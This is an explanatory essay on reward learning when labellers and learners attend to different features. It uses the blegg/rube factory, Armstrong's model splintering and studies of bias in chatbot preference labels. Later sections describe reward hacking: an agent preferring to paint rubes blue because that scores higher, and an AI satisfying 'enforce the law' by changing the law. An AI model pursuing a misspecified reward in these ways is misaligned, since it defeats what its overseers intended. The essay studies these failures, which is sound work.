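# Learning a reward from labels when the labeller uses fewer features than the learner observes

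## A labeller who sorts by colour and a learner that sees more

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a machine can bring about, and a machine trained on that function looks for behaviour that maximises the total. The function is easy to write down for a board game but not for most of what people want from a machine, so engineers often use reward learning, in which the machine infers the function from people's demonstrations of a task, their choices between two attempts, or the labels they attach to examples. The simplest label is a yes or a no, as when someone goes through a pile of objects and marks the ones to keep.

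What a machine can infer depends on the features it has to work with, a feature being any property by which situations or objects differ, such as colour, shape or distance from a wall. A common choice, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, adopt for a robot arm, is to make the reward a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

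Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in situation $s$, and $w_i$ is how much that feature counts. The robot does not know the person's true weights, and the person's teaching is its evidence about them.

The evidence is patchy, because people attend to only a few features at a time. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. This could mean that the laptop doesn't matter, or that the person just didn't think about it. The paper's model of the demonstrator multiplies each weight $w_i$ by an attention factor $\beta_i$. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, so is the product, whatever the value of $w_i$, and the demonstrations look the same whether the person cares a great deal about the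 laptop or not at all. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) makes the general point that many common forms of feedback are underspecified in this way, because similar demonstrations can fit many reward functions.

Learning from labels has a similar problem. Suppose a person labels objects by colour, and every red object in the pile is also a cube. In the laptop example, the distance varied freely and the robot could not tell what to make of the variation. Here, colour and shape never vary separately, so a machine that observes both cannot tell from the labels which one the person used. This causes no trouble as long as the objects keep coming from the same pile. But the pile is the training environment, the range of situations from which the labelled examples come, and people rarely build a machine to work only there.

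### The factory with two bins

The standard toy case for this problem began as an example about words. In February 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, published a series of short essays on categories, several of them set in the same factory. In *Disguised Queries* (2008), a new worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue eggs, called "bleggs", and one for red cubes, called "rubes". The worker soon finds that the two kinds differ in other ways. For instance, bleggs have fur and glow faintly in the dark, while rubes are smooth.

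Susan, the senior sorter, later explains that the factory separates bleggs from rubes because bleggs contain nuggets of vanadium ore and rubes contain shreds of palladium, both of which industry can use. Colour and fur matter to the factory only as imperfect signs of the metal. About 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. A blue, furred egg found to contain palladium goes in the rube bin. The share containing vanadium falls to 95% for purple bleggs and 92% for hard ones.

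Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later used the factory example in his work on what he calls model splintering. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a model splinters when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. In his version of the factory, a person (the labeller) marks every object in the training environment as a rube or a blegg by colour alone. A machine (the learner) observes colour, shape, luminance and texture, with no reason to ignore any of them and no information about which one the labeller uses. *Neural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky's follow-up to the first factory essay, reduces the list of differences to five, which are enough for Armstrong's version too.

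| Feature | Rube | Blegg | Who takes it into account during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red | blue | labeller and learner |
| Shape | cube | egg | learner |
| Texture | smooth | furred | learner |
| Luminance | dark | glows | learner |
| Interior | palladium | vanadium | neither |

The list is simpler than any a real system would face. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images in which a handwritten zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit would distinguish the classes equally well, and by his count such an image has hundreds of usable features. Which of them are worth listing depends on which ones stop indicating the same class in the data the system later receives.

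### Two models of one conveyor belt

Armstrong has a formal way to compare what the labeller and the learner take into account. A model, for him, is a triple

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

in which $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is the set of situations that the model covers, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that connects them, so that someone who knows some features of a situation can work out how likely the others are. His usual illustration comes from physics. $F$ might hold the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, $E$ the everyday conditions under which the ideal gas law works, and $Q$ the law itself.

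In the labeller's model of the conveyor belt, $F$ contains only colour, $E$ is the training environment, and $Q$ records little more than how often red and blue appear. The learner's $F$ contains four features, and its $Q$ describes how they occur together. In training, a red object is a smooth dark cube with probability 1. A learner with this $Q$ that sees only that an object is red will infer that it is a cube.

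One model refines another when it covers at least the same situations and predicts at least as well in them. More exactly, $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ refines $M$ if two conditions hold. First, there is a map $q$ from some or all of the situations in $E^*$ onto all of $E$. Second, the predictions of $Q^*$, translated by $q$ into the terms of $M$, are at least as good on $E$ as those of $Q$, by a chosen standard such as accuracy or simplicity. The map may send several situations in $E^*$ to the same one in $E$. With gases, $q$ discards the volume taken up by a mole of the particular gas, which the van der Waals equations use and the ideal gas law ignores. On the conveyor belt, the learner's model refines the labeller's, and $q$ discards shape, texture and luminance. It maps a smooth dark red cube to "red" and a furred glowing blue egg to "blue".

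In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls it a pure refinement when the translated probabilities match the old ones exactly. More often, he says, they differ a little because whoever built the better model also found errors in the old one. He thinks the formalism as a whole may be too general. In the factory example, it mostly helps distinguish refining a model from correcting its errors.

If each feature has two values, the labeller's model can represent two kinds of object and the learner's can represent $2^4 = 16$. The training environment contains two of the sixteen, and on those two the extra features do no harm, since any rule based on shape or texture gives the same answers as a rule based on colour. A wider environment would also be harmless, as far as copying the labeller goes, if the learner could perceive only colour, because it would treat a red egg like any other red object. The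 problem arises only when the learner perceives all four features and the environment also contains the other fourteen kinds of object. The learner then has to assign values to objects for which it has no labels, without having been given the labeller's rule, which does cover them (eight of the sixteen kinds are red).

"Refinement" here refers to the difference between what the labeller and the learner take into account. The learner need not have changed between training and use. It may have had the same four inputs throughout, just as most neural networks have a fixed set of inputs.

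### What the labeller does, what the labeller wants, what the learner ends up with

People tend to speak of "the reward" in such a case as if there were one. There are three, and they can all differ.

The labelling rule is the rule the labeller actually applies, such as "red means rube" in Armstrong's version. It may differ from the rule the labeller would state if asked. Susan officially defines a blegg as a blue egg, but when the new worker shows her a purple egg, she calls it a blegg without hesitation because it is furred, flexible and opaque like other bleggs.

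The intended reward is what the labeller wants pursued. Susan's employer wants metal, but somebody else might run the same conveyor belt for another purpose, and the labels alone would not show which purpose was intended. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), a third essay in Yudkowsky's series, illustrates this with the question "Is it a blegg?", which can stand in for "Which bin does it go in?" or "Will it glow in the dark?". The two questions have the same answer for most objects, but not for a blue egg with palladium inside. It belongs with the rubes if the metal matters, and with the bleggs if someone wants to know whether it will glow, since such eggs glow about as often as other blue eggs.

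The learned reward is the function the learner has after training. If training went well, it fits the labels, but so do many other functions, which can be found with simple algebra. The learned reward might count red objects, cubes, or some unintuitive mixture of features.

### A red egg, and a red cube full of vanadium

Suppose first that the labeller really does want red things. The factory sells them for a shop window, and their shape doesn't matter. But training gave the learner a reward that counts cubes, so it rejects a red egg that the labelling rule would correctly accept.

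Now suppose that the factory wants palladium, and that the labeller sorted by colour because colour is quick to check. The learner has learned the labeller's rule exactly, so it puts a smooth dark red cube in the rube bin even though the cube contains vanadium. This time the learner's mistake is to copy the labeller faithfully, because the labeller used colour only as a proxy for the metal.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between the two failures. Three learners sort 1,000 red objects from the wider environment: 950 cubes with palladium, 20 cubes with vanadium (about one cube in fifty, mirroring Yudkowsky's figure for bleggs) and 30 eggs with vanadium. One learner counts red objects, another counts cubes, and the third, which can detect the metal, counts objects with palladium. If every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium, all three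 learners fit the labels perfectly.

| Learned reward counts | Objects it accepts as rubes | Errors if redness is wanted | Errors if palladium is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| red objects | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| cubes | 970 | 30 | 20 |
| objects with palladium | 950 | 50 | 0 |

The learner that copies the labeller does best of the three for the shop window and worst for the metal works, so making a learner stick more closely to the labels helps in the first case and hurts in the second. The cube learner, in the middle row, picked the wrong surface feature, yet when palladium is wanted it makes only 20 errors, against 50 for the colour learner, which got the labelling rule right. That advantage depends on which objects contain the palladium. If the thirty eggs contained it instead, the colour learner would make 20 errors and the cube learner 50.

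Both failures have counterparts outside the factory. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer co-written by Armstrong, describes a medical image classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but was actually detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. As with the red egg, the labels matched the right thing and the classifier detected something that came with it, assuming the diagnoses in the training data were sound. The primer also describes CoinRun, a platform game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, agents tended to ignore it and run to the right anyway. CoinRun's reward comes from the game rather than from a person's labels, but the agents made the same kind of mistake.

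Franklin and colleagues illustrate the problem of the vanadium cube with an imaginary police robot that defines death as a stopped heart. That definition worked until the twentieth century because everything else about death accompanied a stopped heart. A robot that still used it would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

The training data may not show which of the two failures to worry about. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is a set of pictures in which smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". The system then gains the ability to change the text. Most people would say its reward should follow the faces rather than the writing, but only because they know why anyone would collect such pictures. As his interviewer Daniel Filan remarks, the answer isn't obvious from the images.

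Anyone training or evaluating such a reward therefore does best to start with the features behind the labels, then work out which rewards the labels allow and which of those the learner is likely to adopt. They need this information to decide whether the learner should follow the labels or what the labels stand for, which the labeller may be unable to see. They also need it to check whether the learner will copy the labeller's mistakes or correct them, and to decide what the learner should do when features that usually occur together no longer do.

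## Finding out which features the labels rest on

A labeller may leave out a feature because they can't observe it, don't pay attention to it, or have no concept for it. Someone who sorts by eye can't see the vanadium inside a red cube. A labeller who sorts only by colour can see the cube's shape but doesn't use it. As an example of a missing concept, suppose the palladium cubes had a pattern of fine scratches that a metallurgist would recognise as a sign of slow cooling. The labeller would see every scratch but wouldn't group them into a pattern.

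The labels look the same in all these cases, so finding the reason requires asking the labeller. Someone can show them two objects that differ only in the feature and ask whether the objects differ. If the labeller can't tell, they need a better instrument, such as a metal detector or a second camera. For example, people judging a simulated robot hand by video once thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the labeller sees the difference at once but hadn't thought about it, a reminder to look may be enough. If they see the difference but can't sort new objects by it, they need an explanation with examples. If they see the difference and say it doesn't matter, the labels may be fine as they are.

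### People who learn one feature and miss another

Reminders and explanations don't always work, though. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people to sort artificial images into five categories. Each image was made of coloured patches grouped into five straight segments, whose arrangement gave the figure its shape. In four of the experiments, each category could be identified either by its shape or by one other feature: a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average patch size, or the colour of the whole figure.

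Twenty-five people took part in each version. In each of 300 trials, they saw an image for one second, guessed its category and learned whether they were right. Test images between the training blocks separated the two features. Some combined the shape from one category with the other feature from a different category, and some had only one of the two features.

When the alternative to shape was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people learned the shape and ignored the alternative. They scored 20–24% on test images without a usable shape, where chance was 20%. The researchers then made shape less reliable than the alternative by giving only 80% of the training images a diagnostic shape but all of them the other feature. People still relied on shape, and scored 18–24% on test images without a usable one.

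Whole-figure colour was the exception. When colour and shape predicted the category equally well, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was the better predictor, 18 relied mainly on colour and 7 on shape. Few people used both features, although that would have been the best strategy.

Poor eyesight doesn't explain this. In a pilot study, people had to click where a highlighted patch had been, and their median error was only a quarter of the patch's width. Competition from shape isn't the whole explanation either. Malhotra and colleagues ran a version with no consistent shape, and people scored 99% with whole-figure colour and 52% with patch size, but stayed at chance with segment colour and patch location. The researchers also told new participants which feature to look for, highlighted it in examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the bonus. The results did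 not differ significantly from the earlier ones, though with only ten people per feature, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The researchers suspect that matching these features to categories takes more working memory than people have. If so, a fourth reason for coarse labels is that the labeller can see the feature and knows it matters, but can't use it fast enough for the task. The remedy would presumably be a tool that extracts the feature and displays it separately.

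Convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, did nearly the opposite on the same images. They leaned towards the non-shape feature even when both predicted equally well, and relied on it almost exclusively when it predicted better. They also learned all four non-shape features when there was no shape to learn. Training the network beforehand to favour shape didn't prevent this, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers. (What makes a network prefer one feature to another is a subject for a later section.)

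A smaller experiment with children supports the same conclusion. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories defined by size, shape or pattern to 24 children aged five to seven, and trained a convolutional network on the same material. The children were about 22 percentage points more accurate with shape than with size, and extra labels didn't reliably help them. In the hardest condition, where the examples also varied in other ways, children who had received every label scored 90% on shape and 48% on size, while the network scored 60% on shape and 100% on size.

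In both experiments, people learned categories from someone else's labels, whereas Susan supplies her own. The results are therefore evidence more about how a labeller acquires a rule than about how they apply it. They suggest that a person and a network looking at the same objects can come to use different features even when neither makes a mistake during training.

### What sways people who compare chatbot answers

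The largest collections of human labels today are comparisons of answers from language models. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and developers train a reward model to predict the choice. Developers typically tell people to pick the better or more helpful answer, but the choices also vary with features that the instructions don't mention.

The usual way to find these is regression, which estimates how much each candidate feature changes the chance that an answer wins. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, fit this equation for one feature at a time:

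$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\,z + g\,\ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Including $\ell$ separates the effect of a feature such as "gives more examples" from the effect of length. The team finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that picks out recurring differences between paired answers, rather than choosing them in advance. A language model then describes each feature in words. Together these features account for about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieves.

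*BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting such biases in training, measures length directly in MultiPref, a set of human comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counts how often people chose the answer with a given feature when the other answer lacked it.

| Feature of the answer | Data | Effect on human choices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1.5 times as many words | MultiPref | wins 73% of the time | *BA-DPO* |
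| markdown formatting, when only one answer has it | MultiPref | wins about 73% of the time | *BA-DPO* |
| lists or similar structure | Skywork sample | wins 65.5% of the time | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| jargon | Skywork sample | wins 54.4% of the time | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 points, length held constant | Movva and colleagues |
| uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 points, length held constant | Movva and colleagues |
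| a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 points, length held constant | Movva and colleagues |
| definitive opinions in place of neutrality | PRISM | −8 points, length held constant | Movva and colleagues |

The last three rows show that a confident tone helps in some settings and hurts in others, so biases found in one dataset can't be assumed to hold in another. Their sizes vary too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer answer reproduces only about 57% of human labels in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 58% in PRISM. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only a modest influence. The 73% figure for MultiPref is probably higher than the 57% partly because it leaves out pairs of similar length, while the 57% covers nearly all pairs.

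None of these figures proves that people choose an answer because of its length. In the comparisons behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the one written to be better in 99.3% of cases, so the labels alone could hardly show which feature people were using. The researchers had 12 of the original annotators judge pairs again, this time with the answer written to be better as the shorter one. Even so, the paper cautions that the comparison doesn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

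A reward model may rely on such a feature more than the people did. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be, for instance, wordier or more flattering. On the resulting pairs of answers, the features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Across all the models tested, the model's preferred answer differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Training on extra examples that penalise the features cut this to 32.5%, though disagreement on structure and flattery rose slightly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some models trained not to favour long answers now preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

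Developers also use language models in place of human labellers, and these models can add their own biases. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five language models chose it more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but gaps that large would matter if a larger study confirmed them.

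Regression describes a whole dataset. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) instead looks for individual labels that may rest on length, by estimating how much each training label worsens a reward model's judgements on a small reference set of concise answers. Four annotators, two of them authors, rechecked the 100 most suspicious labels in HH-RLHF and disagreed with 47, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

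### Changing one feature at a time

Regression is no help with the rubes. Code colour as $c = +1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and shape as $s = +1$ for a cube and $-1$ for an egg. In the training environment $c$ always equals $s$, so

$$w_c c + w_s s = (w_c + w_s)c$$

and regression can estimate only the sum of the two weights. Movva and colleagues would say that the labels don't contain a measurable preference between colour and shape, since a preference is measurable only if the feature varies within the pairs. More red cubes and blue eggs won't change that. Somebody has to paint an egg red.

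A paired test does this systematically. Here is how one would go with a colour-only labeller, starting from a smooth dark red cube (the example and its numbers are own calculations):

| Feature changed | Object shown | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | smooth dark red cube | rube |
| colour | smooth dark blue cube | blegg |
| shape | smooth dark red egg | rube |
| texture | furred dark red cube | rube |
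| luminance | smooth glowing red cube | rube |

Changing the colour changes the label, and changing the shape never does. But testing changes to only one object can miss features the labeller uses. Suppose the labeller's rule were "a rube must be red *and* a cube". Changing either feature of a red cube would change the label, but changing just one feature of a blue egg would not, so a tester who used only blue eggs would conclude that neither feature mattered.

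The 16 kinds of object form 32 pairs that differ in exactly one feature, eight for each feature. Labelling each kind once is enough to compare the labels in all 32 pairs. The colour-only labeller gives the two objects different labels in all eight pairs that differ in colour, and the same label in the other 24.

If the labeller gives the wrong label by mistake 5% of the time, the two labels in a shape pair will differ in $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of cases even though shape plays no part in the rule. The tester should therefore show some identical objects twice to measure how often the labels differ by mistake. A small test can also miss a feature that the labeller uses. If the labels match in all of eight independent shape pairs, the labeller could still respond to shape up to 31% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

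It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. A language model asked to make an answer longer may also change its tone or introduce a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly addressed this by rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that both carried whatever traces rewriting leaves. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs.

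A paired test reveals only the labelling rule, which, as with the red cube full of vanadium, need not be what the labeller wants.

### Asking the labeller

It is often quicker to ask people about the features directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two mushrooms and then say which one has the better colour, size and so on. The learner trains on a weighted sum of two errors, one for predicting which mushroom people choose and the other for predicting which they prefer on each feature. This assumes that the reward is a sum of separate feature values and that people have preferences about individual features. The second assumption can fail. In the paper's example, someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour.

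People can also explain in their own words which features decided their choice, and the learner then treats every feature they didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It makes new training examples by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two objects and keeping the label. In tests on mushroom foraging and flight booking, learning from both choices and explanations produced accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and asking for explanations didn't significantly increase people's effort.

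On the conveyor belt this would work well. Suppose a labeller picks the smooth dark red cube over the furred glowing blue egg as the better rube and says "because of the colour". More examples of the same two kinds of object could not show that the choice rests on colour. Given the explanation, swapping the shapes produces a new example in which a red egg beats a blue cube. The three unmentioned features allow seven such swaps (own calculation), and together with the original pair they cover all 16 kinds of object.

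The weakness of this method is that labellers may leave out a feature because they overlooked it or couldn't see it, not only because they consider it irrelevant. If the learner can detect the metal inside an object and treats it as an unmentioned feature, it will create an example in which a red cube full of vanadium is preferred to a blue egg full of palladium, although a palladium factory would want the reverse.

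People also don't always know the reasons for their own judgements. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 participants in PRISM, who first said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity and then rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't mention, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the qualities it did ask about. Participants' stated values didn't predict how much weight they gave to length.

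Yet their statements did carry some information about their choices. People who put a high priority on a quality tended to favour models that other participants perceived as having it. Those who asked for shorter answers in written feedback did give length less weight, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Movva and colleagues also found some agreement between reasons and choices. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60.4% of annotators' explanations matched at least one feature that their method had identified as active in the pair, against 33.3% for features picked at random. Asking labellers about a particular object therefore seems more promising than asking about their values in general, and a few paired tests can check the answers.

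### When the learner lacks the labeller's feature

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has a notation for labellers and learners that take different things into account. In the same situation, the human observes $o_H$ and the robot observes $o_R$. Each turns their observations into a representation, $\phi_H(o_H)$ or $\phi_R(o_R)$, that keeps what seems relevant to the task. The human's reward $r_H$ is a function of $\phi_H$, so their labels also depend on $\phi_H$. But the robot interprets the labels as if they depended on $\phi_R$, so it may learn the wrong reward if the two representations differ.

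The paper proposes a measure of how well the representations match:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{T}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term measures how closely a linear transformation $F$ can recover the human's representation from the robot's, over all situations. The second subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each dimension of the robot's representation, because each extra dimension could pick up an irrelevant correlation.

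For the rubes, $\phi_H$ is colour alone. A learner with all four features recovers it exactly by ignoring the other three and scores $-4\lambda$, while a learner with only colour scores $-\lambda$. A learner with a black-and-white camera registers only shape, texture and luminance. Over all 16 kinds of object, with features coded as $\pm 1$, these give no information about colour, so the squared error is 16 and the score is $-16 - 3\lambda$. On the two training objects alone, the same learner has no error and scores $-3\lambda$, which beats the four-feature learner's $-4\lambda$ even though only the four-feature learner can see colour (own calculations). The measure is therefore useful here only if the sum includes situations beyond the training environment.

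The black-and-white camera illustrates the opposite mismatch, in which the robot lacks a feature the person uses. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop. The person pushes the arm aside, but the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so it can't account for the push. The researchers model the person as choosing a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$. Here $\beta$ is a single number, unlike the attention factors $\beta_i$ for separate features, and a high value means the person's behaviour fits the robot's features well. If the estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks for help.

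The person then teaches the feature directly. They place the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until the distance seems safe. Each movement is a feature trace. The feature's value should fall at every step, so a trace with 11 recorded positions gives 55 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot then returns to the original push and works out how much the feature should count. The traces need to start at different heights and go in different directions, or the network may learn something else that changes along the way. The researchers had a similar problem when they trained on positions and orientations together, which was surprisingly difficult because the two were correlated. They report results only for one or the other.

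*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of this work, explains why it helps to teach the feature separately. A robot that sees a single demonstration of keeping the cup away from the laptop might infer that the person likes upright cups or curved paths. A robot that already knows about distance from laptops has a much better chance of guessing right. In most tests, teaching features first gave better rewards than learning everything from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

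The low-$\beta$ warning works only when the robot has too few features. A learner that observes colour, shape, texture and luminance can fit every label in the training environment, so its confidence stays high even if it has learned a reward based on shape.

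## Working out which rewards the labels allow

A little algebra shows which weighted sums of features fit the labels from the conveyor belt. Code each feature the learner observes as 1 if it has the value typical of rubes (red, cube, smooth, dark) and 0 if it has the value typical of bleggs. The reward is then

$$R(x) = w_{\text{red}}x_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{cube}}x_{\text{cube}} + w_{\text{smooth}}x_{\text{smooth}} + w_{\text{dark}}x_{\text{dark}}$$

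Suppose a rube label is worth 1 and a blegg label 0. Every blegg in the training environment has four zeros, so it scores 0 whatever the weights. Every rube has four ones, so it scores the sum of the weights. The labels therefore impose only one condition:

$$w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{cube}} + w_{\text{smooth}} + w_{\text{dark}} = 1$$

Three of the weights can take any value, as long as the fourth brings the sum to the required total. Rewards that meet this condition include one that counts red objects, one that counts cubes, and one that gives 100 for being red and −99 for being a cube.

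Armstrong calls each of these rewards a refactoring of the labeller's. In *Technical Model Refinement Formalism*, he starts with a reward $R$ on the old model and the map $q$ that discards the new features. A reward $R^*$ on the richer model is a refactoring of $R$ if

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

for every situation $e^*$ that $q$ translates into the old model. In other words, $R^*$ may use any features it likes as long as the old situations keep their old values. If the labeller makes no mistakes, the refactorings of the labelling rule are the compatible rewards, meaning all the reward functions that agree with every label.

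Weighted sums are only some of the rewards that fit the labels. Fourteen of the sixteen kinds of object never appear in training, and a rule that sorts objects into two bins can put each of those fourteen in either one. There are therefore $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ sorting rules compatible with the labels (own calculation). The labels also don't limit how large the reward can be for something that never happened in training. If no training object was cracked, a reward that counts red objects and adds 100 for every crack fits the labels perfectly.

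More data of the same sort wouldn't shorten the list of rewards that fit the labels. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data. They also analyse how much this ambiguity matters for different uses of the reward.

### A reward that gets colour backwards

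Armstrong's own example is a reward that the learner could pick up in training:

$$R = x_{\text{cube}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{smooth}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{dark}} - x_{\text{red}}$$

The weights sum to 1, so the reward fits every label, even though redness lowers an object's score and the labeller looks only at redness. The table gives the scores for all sixteen kinds of object (own calculation). A score above 0.5 means "rube" and a score below 0.5 means "blegg".

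| Shape, texture, luminance | Score if red | Sorted as | Score if blue | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube, smooth, dark | 1 | rube (right) | 2 | rube (wrong) |
| cube, smooth, glowing | 0.5 | tie | 1.5 | rube (wrong) |
| cube, furred, dark | 0.5 | tie | 1.5 | rube (wrong) |
| cube, furred, glowing | 0 | blegg (wrong) | 1 | rube (wrong) |
| egg, smooth, dark | 0 | blegg (wrong) | 1 | rube (wrong) |
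| egg, smooth, glowing | −0.5 | blegg (wrong) | 0.5 | tie |
| egg, furred, dark | −0.5 | blegg (wrong) | 0.5 | tie |
| egg, furred, glowing | −1 | blegg (wrong) | 0 | blegg (right) |

The reward gets 2 kinds right, ties on 4 and gets 10 wrong when judged by colour. The 2 it gets right are the 2 from the training environment. The same reward gets 10 right, ties on 4 and gets 2 wrong when judged by shape, so this learner's reward is close to a shape rule but not exactly one.

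The 2 in the top row matters most if the learner can act as well as sort. A smooth dark blue cube scores twice as much as a real rube, so an agent that maximises this reward would prefer to paint rubes blue. For any compatible weighted sum, the highest possible score is 1 plus the combined size of the negative weights (own calculation). An ordinary rube therefore gets the highest possible score only if no weight is negative. Otherwise, the highest-scoring object is one that nobody labelled.

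Unfamiliar objects can appear even in the training environment, because the agent can produce them itself. *Reward Splintering for AI Design*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives a similar example. An AI learns to enforce the law from examples in which the law is fixed. Once it is powerful enough to influence the law, it can satisfy "enforce the law" by changing the law, and the examples don't rule this out. Armstrong suggests extra caution about correlations that depend on the agent's own choices.

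### Objects seen only by their colour

Armstrong argues that the learner can still score an object correctly when it sees only the object's colour, even though its reward has the wrong sign on that feature. It can fill in the three missing features using its probability distribution $Q$ from training. A red object then scores $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 1$, and a blue object, for which it fills in three zeros, scores 0. Both scores are correct. This works for any weights that sum to 1, since the inferred object is always one of the two from training.

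The argument is valid, but it relies on the old correlations. Suppose that in the wider environment each of the other three features matches the colour with probability $p$, and that the learner knows this. Its expected scores are then

$$\text{red: } 2p - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{blue: } 2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$, red objects score 0.8 and blue ones 0.2, so the learner still sorts both correctly. At $p = 0.75$, both score 0.5. Below $p = 0.75$, the learner gets every object wrong, and if the features are independent of colour ($p = 0.5$), red objects score 0 and blue ones 1 (own calculation).

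Armstrong has the learner keep its old $Q$ when it moves to the wider environment. This learner still sorts colour-only objects correctly at any $p$, but only because it wrongly believes that everything red is a cube. When the lights come up and it sees a furred glowing red egg, the score drops from 1 to −1. If all sixteen kinds are equally common, it sorts every object correctly when it can see only colour, but only two of the sixteen kinds when it can see everything. A test in which the learner sees only colour would make this reward look much better than it is.

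### When extra features do no harm

Extra features do no harm among ordinary rubes and bleggs, and Armstrong shows that this can hold even when the colours vary a little. Suppose some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs are bluish-purple. The reward "count red objects" then becomes "count red and reddish-purple objects", which still agrees with the count of cubes because the new shades correlate with the other features.

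*Reward Splintering for AI Design* illustrates the same point with an AI that talks to people, each of whom then clicks either "happy" or "disappointed". In training, a click on "happy" earns a reward of 1. The AI later starts to register whether people were in a good mood beforehand, which helps it predict the clicks but gives no reason to think the reward depends on anything other than clicks. Then it starts to register smiles, which match the rewards almost perfectly. Smiles and clicks on "happy" are now both candidate rewards, but as long as they go together, an AI that maximises one also maximises the other.

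The problem arises when smiling and clicking stop occurring together. Some people smile and leave without clicking, while bored people click at random. Armstrong uses the term reward splintering for the stage when rewards that fit the labels equally well start to differ in situations that actually arise.

Features that never occur together can cause the same trouble as features that always do. In another of the post's examples, an AI works as both a police officer and a social worker. Some of its training cases involve a satisfaction survey and no law to enforce, and others involve a law and no survey. Every label is clear, but none covers a case in which enforcing the law makes someone unhappy. A further feature, the programmers' approval, might even help here. If the AI comes to represent it, the AI could treat happiness and law enforcement as things the programmers approve of, and use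 approval to settle the conflict.

### Ruling out "every red object except that one"

The definition of a refactoring allows arbitrary exceptions for new objects. If the wider environment contains a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one red, dark, furred cube, counting red objects and counting smooth objects give different totals, as one would expect. But if the extra object is a normal rube, with palladium inside, one refactoring can count all red objects and another can count all red objects except this one. Both keep all the old values, yet they give different totals. By this standard, a reward would splinter whenever the factory received another rube, or even if the training environment ran for a few seconds longer.

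Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence alone can't show which word to use for emeralds examined later.

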